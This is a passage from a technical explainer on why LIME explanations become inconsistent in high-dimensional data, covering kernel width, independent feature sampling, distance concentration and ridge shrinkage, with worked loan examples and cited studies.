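# Why LIME explanations can be inconsistent in high-dimensional data: the kernel and the feature-independence assumption

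## How LIME builds an explanation and how two explanations can disagree

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It varies the input at random many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. For a loan decision, they might show that the applicant's income raised the score and existing debt lowered it. LIME works on any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and more than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025).

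Running LIME twice on the same prediction can produce two different lists of important features, and the problem tends to get worse as the number of features grows. Much of the inconsistency comes from two parts of the method. The sampler creates altered inputs by changing each feature independently of the others, and the kernel is a function that sets how much each altered input counts.

### The problem and the objective

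A black-box model is one that a user can query but not inspect, either because its owner keeps it private or because it has too many parameters for anyone to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to explain single predictions in a way that a person could read and that would be accurate near the input. To illustrate its use, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture behind the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

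Write ξ for the instance, the single input whose prediction needs explaining, and f for the black-box model. LIME describes inputs through interpretable features, which are yes/no statements such as "this word is present" or "this image region is visible". The instance itself gets a yes on all of them. Each perturbed sample xᵢ, an artificial input made by changing some features of ξ, gets a vector zᵢ of ones and zeros. LIME then looks for the surrogate g, a simple model of the yes/no features, that minimises

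Σᵢ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + Ω(g).

The sum is a weighted squared loss: it grows when the surrogate's output differs from the model's, and it grows faster for samples with a large weight wᵢ. The term Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a linear model with at most K features and to infinity for anything longer, which simply caps the length of the explanation. The weight comes from the kernel,

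wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / (2ν²)),

where Dᵢ is the distance between the sample and the instance and ν is the kernel width. A sample identical to the instance has weight 1, and a small ν makes the weights fall off quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues write the kernel without the 2, and so do Knab and colleagues, so a width of 0.25 in their notation describes a narrower neighbourhood than 0.25 in the formula above.

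The algorithm itself is short:

1. Draw N random yes/no vectors around the all-yes vector of the instance.
2. Turn each vector back into a real input and record the model's output for it.
3. Compute each sample's distance from the instance, and from that its weight.
4. Choose K features. The 2016 version does this with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero.
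5. Fit a weighted linear regression on the chosen features and report its coefficients.

The regression in the last step uses the yes/no vectors, not the raw input, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) states explicitly for document images. When the input changes but its yes/no vector doesn't, any resulting change in the model's output is only noise to the surrogate.

### One table row through the standard library

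Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME for text and images, but their public Python package also handles tabular data, and much of the work on LIME's stability concerns the tabular version. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the closest mathematical account of that version. It follows the default implementation, but without feature selection and, in the proofs, without the small regression penalty.

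Take an invented loan model with four columns. The package first cuts each column of the training data into quartile bins, so that about a quarter of past applicants fall into each. The interpretable feature for a column is then "same bin as the instance". To make a perturbed sample, LIME draws a bin for each column, using that column's frequencies in the training data, and then picks a value inside the bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. One such draw might look like this:

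| Column | Applicant | Applicant's bin | Drawn bin | Drawn value | Yes/no feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 29–38 | 29–38 | 31 | 1 |
| Income ($ thousand) | 52 | 41–60 | up to 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Debt ($ thousand) | 9 | 7–15 | 7–15 | 11 | 1 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 4–9 | over 9 | 14 | 0 |

LIME draws each column independently of the others. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two columns may be highly correlated in the training data with "no trace of it" in the samples. In the invented draw, a 31-year-old has spent 14 years in the same job, which is possible but odd. With more columns, such oddities accumulate and can distort the explanation.

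LIME next feeds the drawn values to the model and gets, say, an approval probability of 0.48. It also computes the Euclidean distance between the sample's yes/no vector, (1, 0, 1, 0), and the applicant's, (1, 1, 1, 1), which is √2. In general, the distance is the square root of the number of columns that landed in a different bin from the applicant's. How far a value moved outside the bin makes no difference, so an income of $61,000 and one of $600,000 are equally distant from this applicant.

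The LIME package's documentation gives the default width as 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns. For four columns the width is 1.5, and the sample above gets a weight of exp(−2/4.5), or 0.64. A sample that matches the applicant in every bin has weight 1, and one that matches in none has weight 0.41. Some papers, including Garreau and von Luxburg's, give the default as √(0.75d) instead. This is about 15% wider (1.73 for four columns) and raises the lowest weight from 0.41 to 0.51, so anyone reproducing a published result needs to know which width its code used.

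LIME draws 5,000 samples by default. They spread over the whole range of the training data because the sampler picks bins by how common they are, not by how near they are to the applicant. In the loan example, each sampled value has about a one-in-four chance of landing in the applicant's bin for that column, so roughly three quarters of the samples differ from the applicant in at least three of the four columns, and only about 20 of the 5,000 match in all four. Only the kernel makes the explanation local, and its weights can be nearly equal or nearly zero when there are many features.

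Users can turn the binning off. LIME then draws each numerical column from a normal distribution, centred by default on the column's mean in the training data, or optionally on the instance. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) describes the unbinned version, in which points again land all over the data space and each feature is independent of the rest. Results for one version may not hold for the other, since the distances in the unbinned version depend on how far each value moved.

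The last step is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d)² + λ‖β‖².

The penalty strength λ is 1. With thousands of samples, the first term is so much larger than the penalty that Garreau and von Luxburg found the result indistinguishable from plain least squares. The penalty matters only at small kernel widths, which shrink the weights. The package reports up to ten features by default. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds them one at a time; for more, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

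If the coefficient for income is 0.10, the surrogate's output is 0.10 higher for samples with an income between $41,000 and $60,000 than for samples outside that range, when the other yes/no features are equal. The coefficient describes the difference between one bin and all the other bins together. It can easily be misread as the effect of earning a little more, which LIME does not estimate with default binning.

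### Images and text

For an image, LIME first divides the picture into regions of similar colour, known as superpixels. In the default procedure described in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), LIME hides each superpixel with probability 1/2, independently of the others, by filling it with its own average colour. For text, the yes/no features are the distinct words of the document. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that LIME first picks how many of these words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. It then picks which words to remove and deletes every occurrence of each.

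| | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | Same bin as the instance | Region visible | Word present |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine × 100 |
| Kernel width | 0.75√d | 0.25 | 25 |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The text width looks a hundred times larger than the image width, but the two are the same. The text code multiplies the distance by 100, as Mardaoui and Garreau note, so 25 there means 0.25. Cosine distance measures the angle between two vectors, and between a yes/no vector and the all-yes vector it depends only on the share t of features removed:

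D = 1 − √(1 − t).

With a kernel width of 0.25, a sample missing a tenth of its words or image regions gets a weight of 0.98. The weight falls to 0.50 when half are missing and to 0.02 when nine tenths are missing. This width stays the same however many features there are, whereas the width for tabular data grows with the number of columns.

LIME uses the same kernel for images and text but samples them very differently. For a text of 15 distinct words, one sample in 15 is missing exactly one word. For an image with 15 regions, only about one sample in 2,200 has exactly one region hidden, because LIME decides whether to hide each region by a coin flip, and 15 flips rarely come up almost all the same. Real images often have around a hundred regions, and *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that almost no sample is then close to the original picture.

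### Four kinds of disagreement

Two explanations can differ because the random seed changed, someone changed a setting, or the instance changed slightly. An explanation can also disagree with the model it is meant to describe. Papers often group some of these problems together. Knab and colleagues separate stability from fidelity, but their "stability issue" covers small changes in the input, the perturbation process and the model, as well as repeated runs with no changes. Visani and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which LIME is stable if repeated calls under the same conditions give statistically equal explanations. It helps to separate these problems because a method that fixes one may not fix the others.

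**Between random seeds.** The model, the instance and every setting stay the same, and only the random samples change. The usual measure here is the Jaccard index, which compares two sets by dividing the number of items they share by the number of items that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one run lists income, debt and age, and another lists income, debt and years in the job, they share two of the four distinct features, so J is 0.5. Visani and colleagues divide by the length of the list instead, which gives 2/3 for the same pair, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. J does not depend on order, so two runs that list the same two features in opposite order score a perfect 1.

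In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) avoided this by computing the index separately for the top feature, the top two, and so on up to five. They ran LIME 20 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, using 1,000 samples per run and lasso selection instead of the package's current defaults. The average scores were 0.61, 1.0, 1.0, 0.66 and 0.59. Every run agreed on the top two features but not on which came first, and a split of 15 runs to 5 would give a score of 0.61. The features in fourth and fifth place varied more. This is one case chosen at random, but it casts some doubt on the statement by Ribeiro and colleagues that their method is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the kernel weights.

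Fixing the random seed makes the runs agree, and *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists it as one way to ensure consistency. The explanation still depends on which samples are drawn, so two analysts who fix different seeds can get different answers, and neither will notice unless they compare. The same paper describes another source of noise, specific to tables, in the step that turns a bin back into a number. Two samples with identical yes/no vectors can have different incomes and so get different outputs from the model. With images, the yes/no vector determines the whole picture once the regions and the fill colour are fixed.

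LIME can give a different explanation when the user changes the kernel width, the number of bins, or the way LIME fills in what it hides. Drawing more samples does not remove this disagreement, because runs with different settings converge to different explanations. *GLIME* (2023) reports a test on images that changed only the reference, the picture that supplies the content of hidden regions. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the average Jaccard index for the single most important region stayed below 0.7.

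Kernel width can have an even stronger effect. In one document that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The documentation of ELI5, a Python package with its own implementation of LIME, also warns that a different neighbourhood size can produce the opposite explanation. Whether such a reversal is a defect depends on what the user wanted to know, because a feature may push the prediction up across the whole dataset but down close to the instance. Both signs are then correct, each at a different scale. However, most users accept the default width without a particular scale in mind.

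**Between nearly identical instances.** Suppose two otherwise identical loan applicants earn $59,900 and $60,100, and a bin edge at $60,000 separates them. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that default tabular LIME gives the same explanation, up to sampling noise, to any two instances that share all their bins. The applicant earning $59,900 therefore gets the same explanation as an otherwise identical applicant earning $42,000, who is in the same income bin, but the explanation can change completely for the applicant earning $60,100.

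A jump like this can come from the model rather than from LIME. If the loan model is a decision tree that splits at $60,000, it treats the two applicants differently, and a good explanation should show that. The jump is an artefact when the model behaves the same way on both sides of the edge.

**Between the explanation and the model.** The three disagreements above are forms of inconsistency. This one is error, and the usual measure of it is R², the coefficient of determination, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

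R² = 1 − Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the model's output for a sample, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's, and ȳ is the weighted mean of the model's outputs. Suppose the model returns 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for four equally weighted samples, and the surrogate returns 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. The squared errors add up to 0.04 and the squared deviations from the mean to 0.20, so R² is 0.8. A surrogate that returned 0.5 every time would score 0.

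The LIME package returns an R² with each explanation. By default, it fits the explanation with scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Ridge*, which can weight the samples when computing this score. But the score measures fit over all the perturbed samples, and for tabular data those are spread across the full range of the data. An explanation can therefore have a respectable R² but poor local fidelity, meaning that it matches the model poorly close to the instance.

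Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly non-linear even near the instance. They also tested LIME where the right answer was known, using text classifiers restricted to at most ten features per document. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the conditions were favourable. They used 15,000 samples per explanation, three times today's default, and tuned the kernel width by cross-validation.

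LIME can give the same wrong explanation every time. For example, an image model might output 1 when two particular regions are both visible and 0 otherwise. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the surrogate for models like this one. When the model needs all the regions that a shape spans, those regions get equal coefficients. With two regions and a kernel so wide that all samples count equally, each coefficient is 1/2 and the least-squares intercept is −1/4.

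| Regions visible | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |

With enough samples, every run gives these numbers to within a small margin. The same two regions rank highest each time, so the Jaccard index for the top two is 1. Yet the surrogate is off by 0.25 in every row, including the first, which is the instance itself, and R² is 2/3. The explanation identifies the right regions but assigns half the effect to each, when either one alone has no effect. Drawing more samples brings the surrogate's prediction for the instance closer to 0.75, while the model's output is 1.

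## What the kernel weights do as the number of features grows

The kernel can make an explanation local only if some samples are clearly nearer to the instance than the rest. With many features, almost none are, so a wide kernel gives all the samples nearly equal weight, while a narrow one gives them weights so small that the regression penalty, rather than the model, determines the coefficients.

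### Why distances become alike

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues studied database searches for the stored record closest to a query. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999), they proved that under broad conditions the nearest record is hardly any nearer than the farthest once there are enough dimensions. Let D_min and D_max be the distances from the query to the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of points. If the variance of Dᵖ/E[Dᵖ] goes to zero for some positive constant p as dimensions are added, then for every ε > 0

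P[D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min] → 1.

The condition concerns the spread of the distances relative to their average. It holds, for example, when the dimensions are independent and follow the same distribution. The squared distance is then a sum of d independent random amounts, so its mean grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d.

Default tabular LIME meets this condition. With quartile bins, a sampled value lands outside the instance's bin with probability 3/4. The number of mismatches m therefore has mean 3d/4 and variance 3d/16, and m is also the squared distance. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives 1/(3d), which goes to zero. In a typical run of 5,000 random samples, the distances look roughly like this:

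| Features | Nearest sample | Farthest sample | Farthest ÷ nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 1.07 |

The gap between the nearest and farthest distances stays close to 1.75 in every row, while the distances themselves keep growing. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that Beyer and colleagues proved only that the gap grows more slowly than the distance to the nearest point, although distance concentration is sometimes described as the gap itself shrinking to zero. The effect on the kernel weights therefore depends on how the kernel width grows with d.

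In simulations, Beyer and colleagues saw the effect with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. They also described cases where it does not occur. If every dimension is a copy of the first, the points lie on a line and adding dimensions changes nothing. Near points also remain distinguishable from far ones when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them. Correlation alone does not guarantee that the effect is avoided, since in one of their examples every dimension is correlated with every other and the distances still converge. But real tables with strongly related columns can behave as if they had far fewer dimensions. LIME does not benefit from this because it samples each column separately, which removes the relations that might have kept some samples close.

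### The argument that LIME inherits the problem

Visani and colleagues connected this result to LIME. They pointed out that LIME computes the weights before it selects features, so even an explanation that lists only seven features relies on distances computed over every feature of the model. They argued that when the model has many features, all samples are about equally distant, so the kernel gives them about the same weight and the explanation is no longer local.

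As an example, they trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, on Italian loan data with 100 variables. The model predicted well, but LIME gave many variables low importance and rated almost all of them about equally. For their main study they kept only the 20 most important variables, and they advise others to select features before training too.

The example fits their argument but does not prove it, because they did not vary the kernel width and a model with 100 financial variables may in fact rely a little on many of them. Nearly equal weights alone also do not make the coefficients nearly equal. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient, by a factor that does not depend on the kernel width. A variable that matters a lot can therefore still stand out when every sample counts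 the same, but the explanation is no longer tied to the region around this applicant.

### Counting the samples that matter

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how evenly the weights are spread. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. If one sample has weight 1 and nine others have weight 0.01, the effective sample size is about 1.2.

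For quartile bins, a short calculation gives the effective size. Write

a = exp(−1/(2ν²)),

so that each mismatch multiplies a sample's weight by a, and a sample with m mismatches has weight aᵐ. Each feature contributes a factor of 1 with probability 1/4 and a factor of a with probability 3/4. LIME draws the features independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[w] = (1/4 + 3a/4)ᵈ and E[w²] = (1/4 + 3a²/4)ᵈ.

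With n samples, Σw is about n·E[w] and Σw² is about n·E[w²], which gives

effective size ≈ n [(1/4 + 3a/4)² / (1/4 + 3a²/4)]ᵈ.

The bracket is below 1 unless a equals 1, and raising it to the power d magnifies even a small difference from 1. The table compares the default width, 0.75√d, with a fixed width of 1. A typical sample here has the average number of mismatches, 3d/4.

| Features | Typical weight, default width | Effective size of 5,000, default width | Typical weight, ν = 1 | Effective size of 5,000, ν = 1 |
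|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 4,923 (98.5%) | 0.024 | 2,834 (57%) |
| 20 | 0.51 | 4,962 (99.2%) | 0.0006 | 1,606 (32%) |
| 50 | 0.51 | 4,985 (99.7%) | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 292 (6%) |
| 100 | 0.51 | 4,993 (99.9%) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 17 (0.3%) |

At the default width, the typical weight does not depend on the number of features, d. The typical squared distance is 0.75d and 2ν² is 1.125d, so d cancels out and the weight is exp(−2/3), or about 0.51. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, interpret the default as 75% of √d, the largest possible distance between two yes/no vectors. Because the width grows as fast as the distances, the weights do not vanish. But the differences between distances do not grow, so the weights become more alike. With 100 features, about 95% of the samples have weights between 0.48 and 0.55.

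An effective size of 99.9% means that the kernel weights the samples almost equally. Without weights, the average sample matches the instance in 25 of 100 features. Weighting changes this share to 1/(1 + 3a), which is 25.2 of 100 at the default width, so the surrogate is in effect fitted to the whole sampled range.

Turning off binning does not help. For an applicant who is average in all 100 columns, with the columns scaled to the same variance, the effective sample size at the default width is still 98.5%. The wider default that some papers give, √(0.75d), raises the typical weight to 0.61 and makes the weights even more uniform.

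**At a fixed width of 1**, the kernel does distinguish between samples, but it gives almost no weight to most of them and brings the weighted average only slightly closer to the instance. With 100 features, the weighted average sample matches the instance in 35 features instead of 25, and the effective sample size falls to 17. For half of the features to match on average, ν would have to be about 0.67, which makes the effective size n × 0.75ᵈ. With 5,000 samples, that is 282 at 10 features, 16 at 20, and far below one at 50. The kernel can only reweight the samples it gets, and the independent sampler almost never produces one that is close to the instance in most features.

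These figures come from averages over all possible draws, and a single run can appear more reliable than it is. At 100 features and ν = 1, most of the average squared weight comes from samples that match the instance in at least 45 features, but only about one draw in 100,000 matches that many. A run of 5,000 samples therefore usually contains none of them, and the effective size computed from that run's own weights is often several times higher than 17. When a run does include such a sample, that sample alone can carry a quarter or more of the total weight, and the explanation may change a great deal.

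With few features, there can be a usable kernel width between the two failures. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper simulated three correlated features, one of which affected the outcome over only part of its range. For the instances he examined, widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the correct local effect. Below 0.1, the coefficients varied greatly between repeated runs, and above 0.7, LIME gave an average over the whole range. The usable interval was narrower when the model was more complicated. Kopper also notes that what counts as a small width depends strongly on the number of features, so a width that works with three features may not work with 50.

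### How small weights hand the result to the penalty

A low effective sample size makes an explanation noisy. Very small weights cause a separate problem, because LIME's final regression includes a ridge penalty with λ = 1. Shrinking every weight by the same factor would not change the effective sample size or an ordinary least-squares fit, but it does change a ridge fit, because the error term shrinks while the penalty stays the same.

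For a single yes/no feature, with no penalty on the intercept, the ridge coefficient is

β_ridge = β_LS · S / (S + λ), where S = Σ w(z − z̄)².

Here β_LS is the coefficient from weighted least squares, and z̄ is the weighted mean of the feature. The penalty hardly changes the coefficient when S is much larger than 1, halves it when S equals 1, and shrinks it almost to zero when S is close to zero.

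The same formula works for each coefficient of the full surrogate when there are enough samples. LIME draws the features independently and the weight is a product with one factor per feature, so weighting does not make the features correlated. S is then about Wq(1 − q), where W is the total weight and q = 1/(1 + 3a) is the weighted share of matches. With 5,000 samples and ν = 1, the numbers are:

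| Features | Total weight W | Share of each coefficient left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 151 | 97% |
| 20 | 4.6 | 51% |
| 50 | 0.00013 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | effectively none |

In a loan explanation, an income coefficient that should be 0.10 would be 0.05 with 20 features and 0.000003 with 50. At the default kernel width, however, the total weight is about 2,600 for any number of features, and each coefficient shrinks by less than 1%.

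The table leaves out the first row of the data. According to LIME's documentation, the regression code assumes that this row is the original instance, which always has weight 1. At 50 features and ν = 1, that is almost 8,000 times the total weight of the random samples. Including the row reduces the shrinkage somewhat at 20 features. It makes no practical difference at 50 or 100, because the regression needs samples that differ from the instance to estimate each feature's effect, and those samples still have almost no weight.

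The penalty alone need not change how the features rank, because shrinking all coefficients by the same factor preserves their order. But it makes their sizes meaningless and pushes the surrogate towards a constant. The ranking becomes unreliable because so few samples effectively determine the coefficients. Rescaling the weights to an average of 1 would remove most of the shrinkage without any drawback, but at 50 features it would still leave only about 292 effective samples to estimate 50 coefficients.

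### A test with the wrong width

Barrera-Vicent and colleagues produced the vanishing-weight failure experimentally by changing the distance without adjusting the kernel width to match. They trained a random forest on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features and explained its predictions using either Euclidean or Manhattan distance. The Manhattan distance between two yes/no vectors is the number of mismatches, and the Euclidean distance is the square root of that number. They measured stability with an index from Visani and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how often the confidence intervals for the same coefficient overlap across repeated runs.

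| Distance | Kernel width | Typical weight | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.75√d | 0.51 | 99.39 |
| Manhattan | 0.75√d | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.48 |
| Manhattan | 0.75d | 0.61 | 99.35 |

The typical weights come from the kernel formula with the factor of 2, using an average of 22.5 mismatches. Barrera-Vicent and colleagues omit this factor, which would make the small weight even smaller.

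The mismatched width also changed the feature ranking. Features moved an average of 8.7 places in the list of 30 compared with the Euclidean explanation, close to the roughly ten places expected between two random orderings. With the width rescaled, the average move was 0.2 places. The instability therefore came from the width, not from the Manhattan distance, which brought no advantage once the width suited it. The two scores above 99 measure agreement between runs, not locality, and the explanations could hardly have been local with weights this flat.

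### Why the default can still seem reasonable

Garreau and von Luxburg write that when the default width is large, it "becomes redundant", because giving every sample a weight of 1 would have the same result. They still call the default satisfying. They advise choosing a large width because all coefficients go to zero as the width shrinks, and some can change sign at intermediate widths. They consider ν² suitable when it is comparable to the squared distances. The default meets this criterion because its ν² is proportional to d and the squared distance cannot exceed d.

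Their proof also shows why they prefer large widths. It gives a number of samples sufficient to bring LIME's coefficients within a chosen margin of their long-run values. For quartile bins, this number grows with the inverse fourth power of the average weight, (1/4 + 3a/4)ᵈ. At 10 features the average weight is 0.52 at the default width and 0.03 at ν = 1, which makes the required number about 440,000 times larger at ν = 1. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice. Garreau and von Luxburg say the result is hard to use for widths below 1 with more than about ten features.

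This is a good defence of the default if the aim is for repeated runs to agree, but it doesn't address the complaint that the explanation is no longer local. A flat kernel may be enough for a user who wants to know how the model behaves across the whole dataset, but probably not for someone who wants to know why it rejected one unusual applicant.

### Images: the same width with two distances

*GLIME* traces the instability of LIME's image explanations to sample weights that are close to zero. In a picture with 20 regions, a typical sample has 10 hidden. With squared Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, *GLIME* puts this sample's weight at exp(−160), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Its kernel divides the squared distance by the squared width. Dividing by twice the squared width instead would give a weight of about 10⁻³⁵, which is still negligible. Even a sample with one hidden region gets a weight of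 only about 10⁻⁷ under *GLIME*'s kernel, and only about two samples in 100,000 have at most one region hidden.

The penalty then controls the fit. *GLIME* reports that the surrogate was nearly constant at kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5, with an R² close to zero. Removing the penalty made the explanations only slightly more stable, because almost all the weights were still near zero and the regression had too little information to separate the regions. Removing the weights improved stability much more.

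Their calculation is correct, but it does not describe the standard software as documented, which pairs the width of 0.25 with cosine distance. According to the appendix to *GLIME*, the experiments explicitly set the distance to Euclidean, following a recommendation in the original LIME paper. The library's documentation can cause confusion because it describes the image kernel as a function of Euclidean distances, while the function that produces the explanation uses cosine distance by default.

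Under cosine distance, a sample with half its regions hidden has a weight of 0.50 for any number of regions. Under Euclidean distance, its weight is exp(−4d) for d regions, even with the factor of 2 in the kernel, so each extra region divides the weight by about 55.

With the library's defaults, image explanations have the opposite problem. Their weights become more equal as the number of regions grows, because the share of hidden regions gets closer to one half. The effective sample size is about 89% of the actual number of samples at 20 regions and 97% at 100. A thousand samples have a total weight of about 500, so the ridge penalty shrinks each coefficient by only about 1%. Image explanations with these settings can still vary between runs, but vanishing weights are not the reason. *GLIME*'s diagnosis applies to images or tables when someone combines Euclidean distance between yes/no vectors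 with a narrow kernel width that does not grow with d.

With text, many features need not lead to either failure. LIME removes a few words as often as it removes many, so the samples of a long document range from nearly complete to nearly empty, and their distances from the original do not cluster around one value. With cosine distance and the default kernel width, the effective sample size is about 66% of the number of samples, whatever the document's length. With these settings, the weighting also raises the average share of distinct words kept from about 50% to 70%.

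Other packages can change the kernel weights without the user noticing. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a Python wrapper around the LIME library, has a default width of 25 for images, a hundred times the library's own. Cosine distances between yes/no vectors cannot exceed 1, so with that distance every sample gets a weight above 0.999. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* also gives a width of 25 for tables, regardless of the number of columns, which is wider than the library's default for any table with fewer than about 1,100 columns.

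Xplique's *LIME*, a separate implementation, has the opposite risk, because by default it measures Euclidean distance between images pixel by pixel rather than between yes/no vectors. The default kernel width is 45, and the documentation warns that users must adapt this to the size of their inputs, or the weights will all be close to zero and the method may return invalid numbers. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples the number of pixels and so, if the content is otherwise the same, the squared distance. With a Gaussian kernel like LIME's, a weight of 0.3 would then fall to 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. Xplique also uses a ridge penalty of 2 and only 150 samples by default, so the penalty would begin to dominate at larger weights than in the standard library.

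## How kernel width and binning change the reported effects

Even with unlimited samples, a LIME explanation would depend on the kernel width and the bins, and it could misdescribe the model near the instance. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found signs of such systematic error on two standard datasets, COMPAS (criminal defendants) and Adult (census incomes), where LIME's error was no lower with 100,000 samples than with 500.

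### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the limit for default tabular LIME without its ridge penalty. Let p be the number of bins per feature. As before, a = exp(−1/(2ν²)) is the factor by which each mismatch multiplies a sample's weight, and c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)a is the average of that factor over the bins. As the number of samples grows, the coefficient of feature j approaches

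β_j = [p²c² E(w z_j f(x)) − pc E(w f(x))] / [(pc − 1)cᵈ],

where x is a perturbed sample, w is its weight, and z_j is 1 if the sample falls in the instance's bin for feature j. LIME draws the features independently, so E(w) = cᵈ and E(w z_j) = cᵈ⁻¹/p. Substituting these reduces the formula to a difference between two averages:

β_j = A_j − B_j.

A_j is the weighted mean of the model's output over samples in the instance's bin for feature j, and B_j is the corresponding weighted mean over samples in the other bins. The kernel width affects A_j and B_j only through the weights.

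**With a very wide kernel**, all weights equal 1 and the coefficient becomes

β_j = p/(p − 1) · (E[f(x) | same bin as the instance] − E[f(x)]).

Suppose the loan model's average output is 0.50 for samples in the applicant's income bin and 0.41 overall. With four bins, the income coefficient is 4/3 × (0.50 − 0.41) = 0.12, which is also the difference between 0.50 and the average for the other three bins, 0.38. The coefficient doesn't depend on the applicant's age, debt or years in the job, so any other applicant in the same income bin would get the same one.

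With a very narrow kernel, the formula compares samples that match the applicant in every bin with samples that match in every bin except income. This is close to what most users want from a local explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg state that every coefficient goes to zero as the kernel width ν does, but this can't be the limit of their formula, because they also prove that the coefficients of a linear model do not depend on ν. Their plots for a model trained on wine data do show coefficients near zero at the smallest widths.

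The zeros come from the ridge penalty, which the formula leaves out. With 10 features and 5,000 samples, the penalty leaves only about 3% of each coefficient at ν = 0.5, and halving the width again leaves almost nothing. Recovering half of each coefficient at ν = 0.5 would take about 170,000 samples. A user who narrows the kernel and sees all the effects vanish therefore learns nothing about the model.

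With default binning and enough samples, kernel width changes the coefficients only when the model has interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. This follows from the difference A_j − B_j. In an additive model, the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. The terms for the other features have the same weighted average inside and outside the bin, so they cancel. All samples outside the bin carry the same extra factor a for this feature, so that factor cancels too. The width therefore has no effect on the coefficients, however curved each term is.

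### How an effect changes sign

Suppose that having a debt in the applicant's bin raises the approval score by 0.20 for people in the applicant's income bin, but lowers it by 0.10 for everyone else. Age and years in the job do not matter. The debt coefficient is then an average of the two effects,

β_debt = 0.20q − 0.10(1 − q),

where q = 1/(1 + 3a) is the weighted share of samples in the applicant's income bin.

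| Kernel width | Weighted share with matching income | Debt coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | +0.113 |
| 1 | 35% | +0.006 |
| 1.5 (default, 4 columns) | 29% | −0.012 |
| 7.5 (default, 100 columns) | 25% | −0.025 |

For this applicant the effect is +0.20, but LIME's default explanation gives it a small negative coefficient. Drawing more samples would only make the negative sign more certain. Adding 96 columns that the model ignores roughly doubles the coefficient's size, because the default kernel width grows with the number of columns.

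Garreau and von Luxburg observed a sign change of this kind in the wine data. Their model was a kernel regressor, which adds up many bell-shaped functions and so contains interactions between all its features. They ran LIME 100 times at each width, with 1,000 samples per run. One of the first four coefficients changed sign as the width grew, then settled at a stable value. They call this worrying because a user would conclude that the same feature raises the prediction at one width and lowers it at another.

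An effect can also disappear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a simplified version of LIME in which the data follow a normal distribution and the weights depend on the distance between the sample and the instance instead of the number of mismatched bins. Their test model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that it did not use. At ν = 1, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both features. At ν = 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero while the first did not, so the kernel was still wide enough to detect an effect.

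The second feature disappeared because the kernel shifts the centre of the weighted samples. If the data have mean μ and variance σ² in every feature, the weighted samples for feature j are centred at

(ν²μ + σ²ξ_j) / (ν² + σ²),

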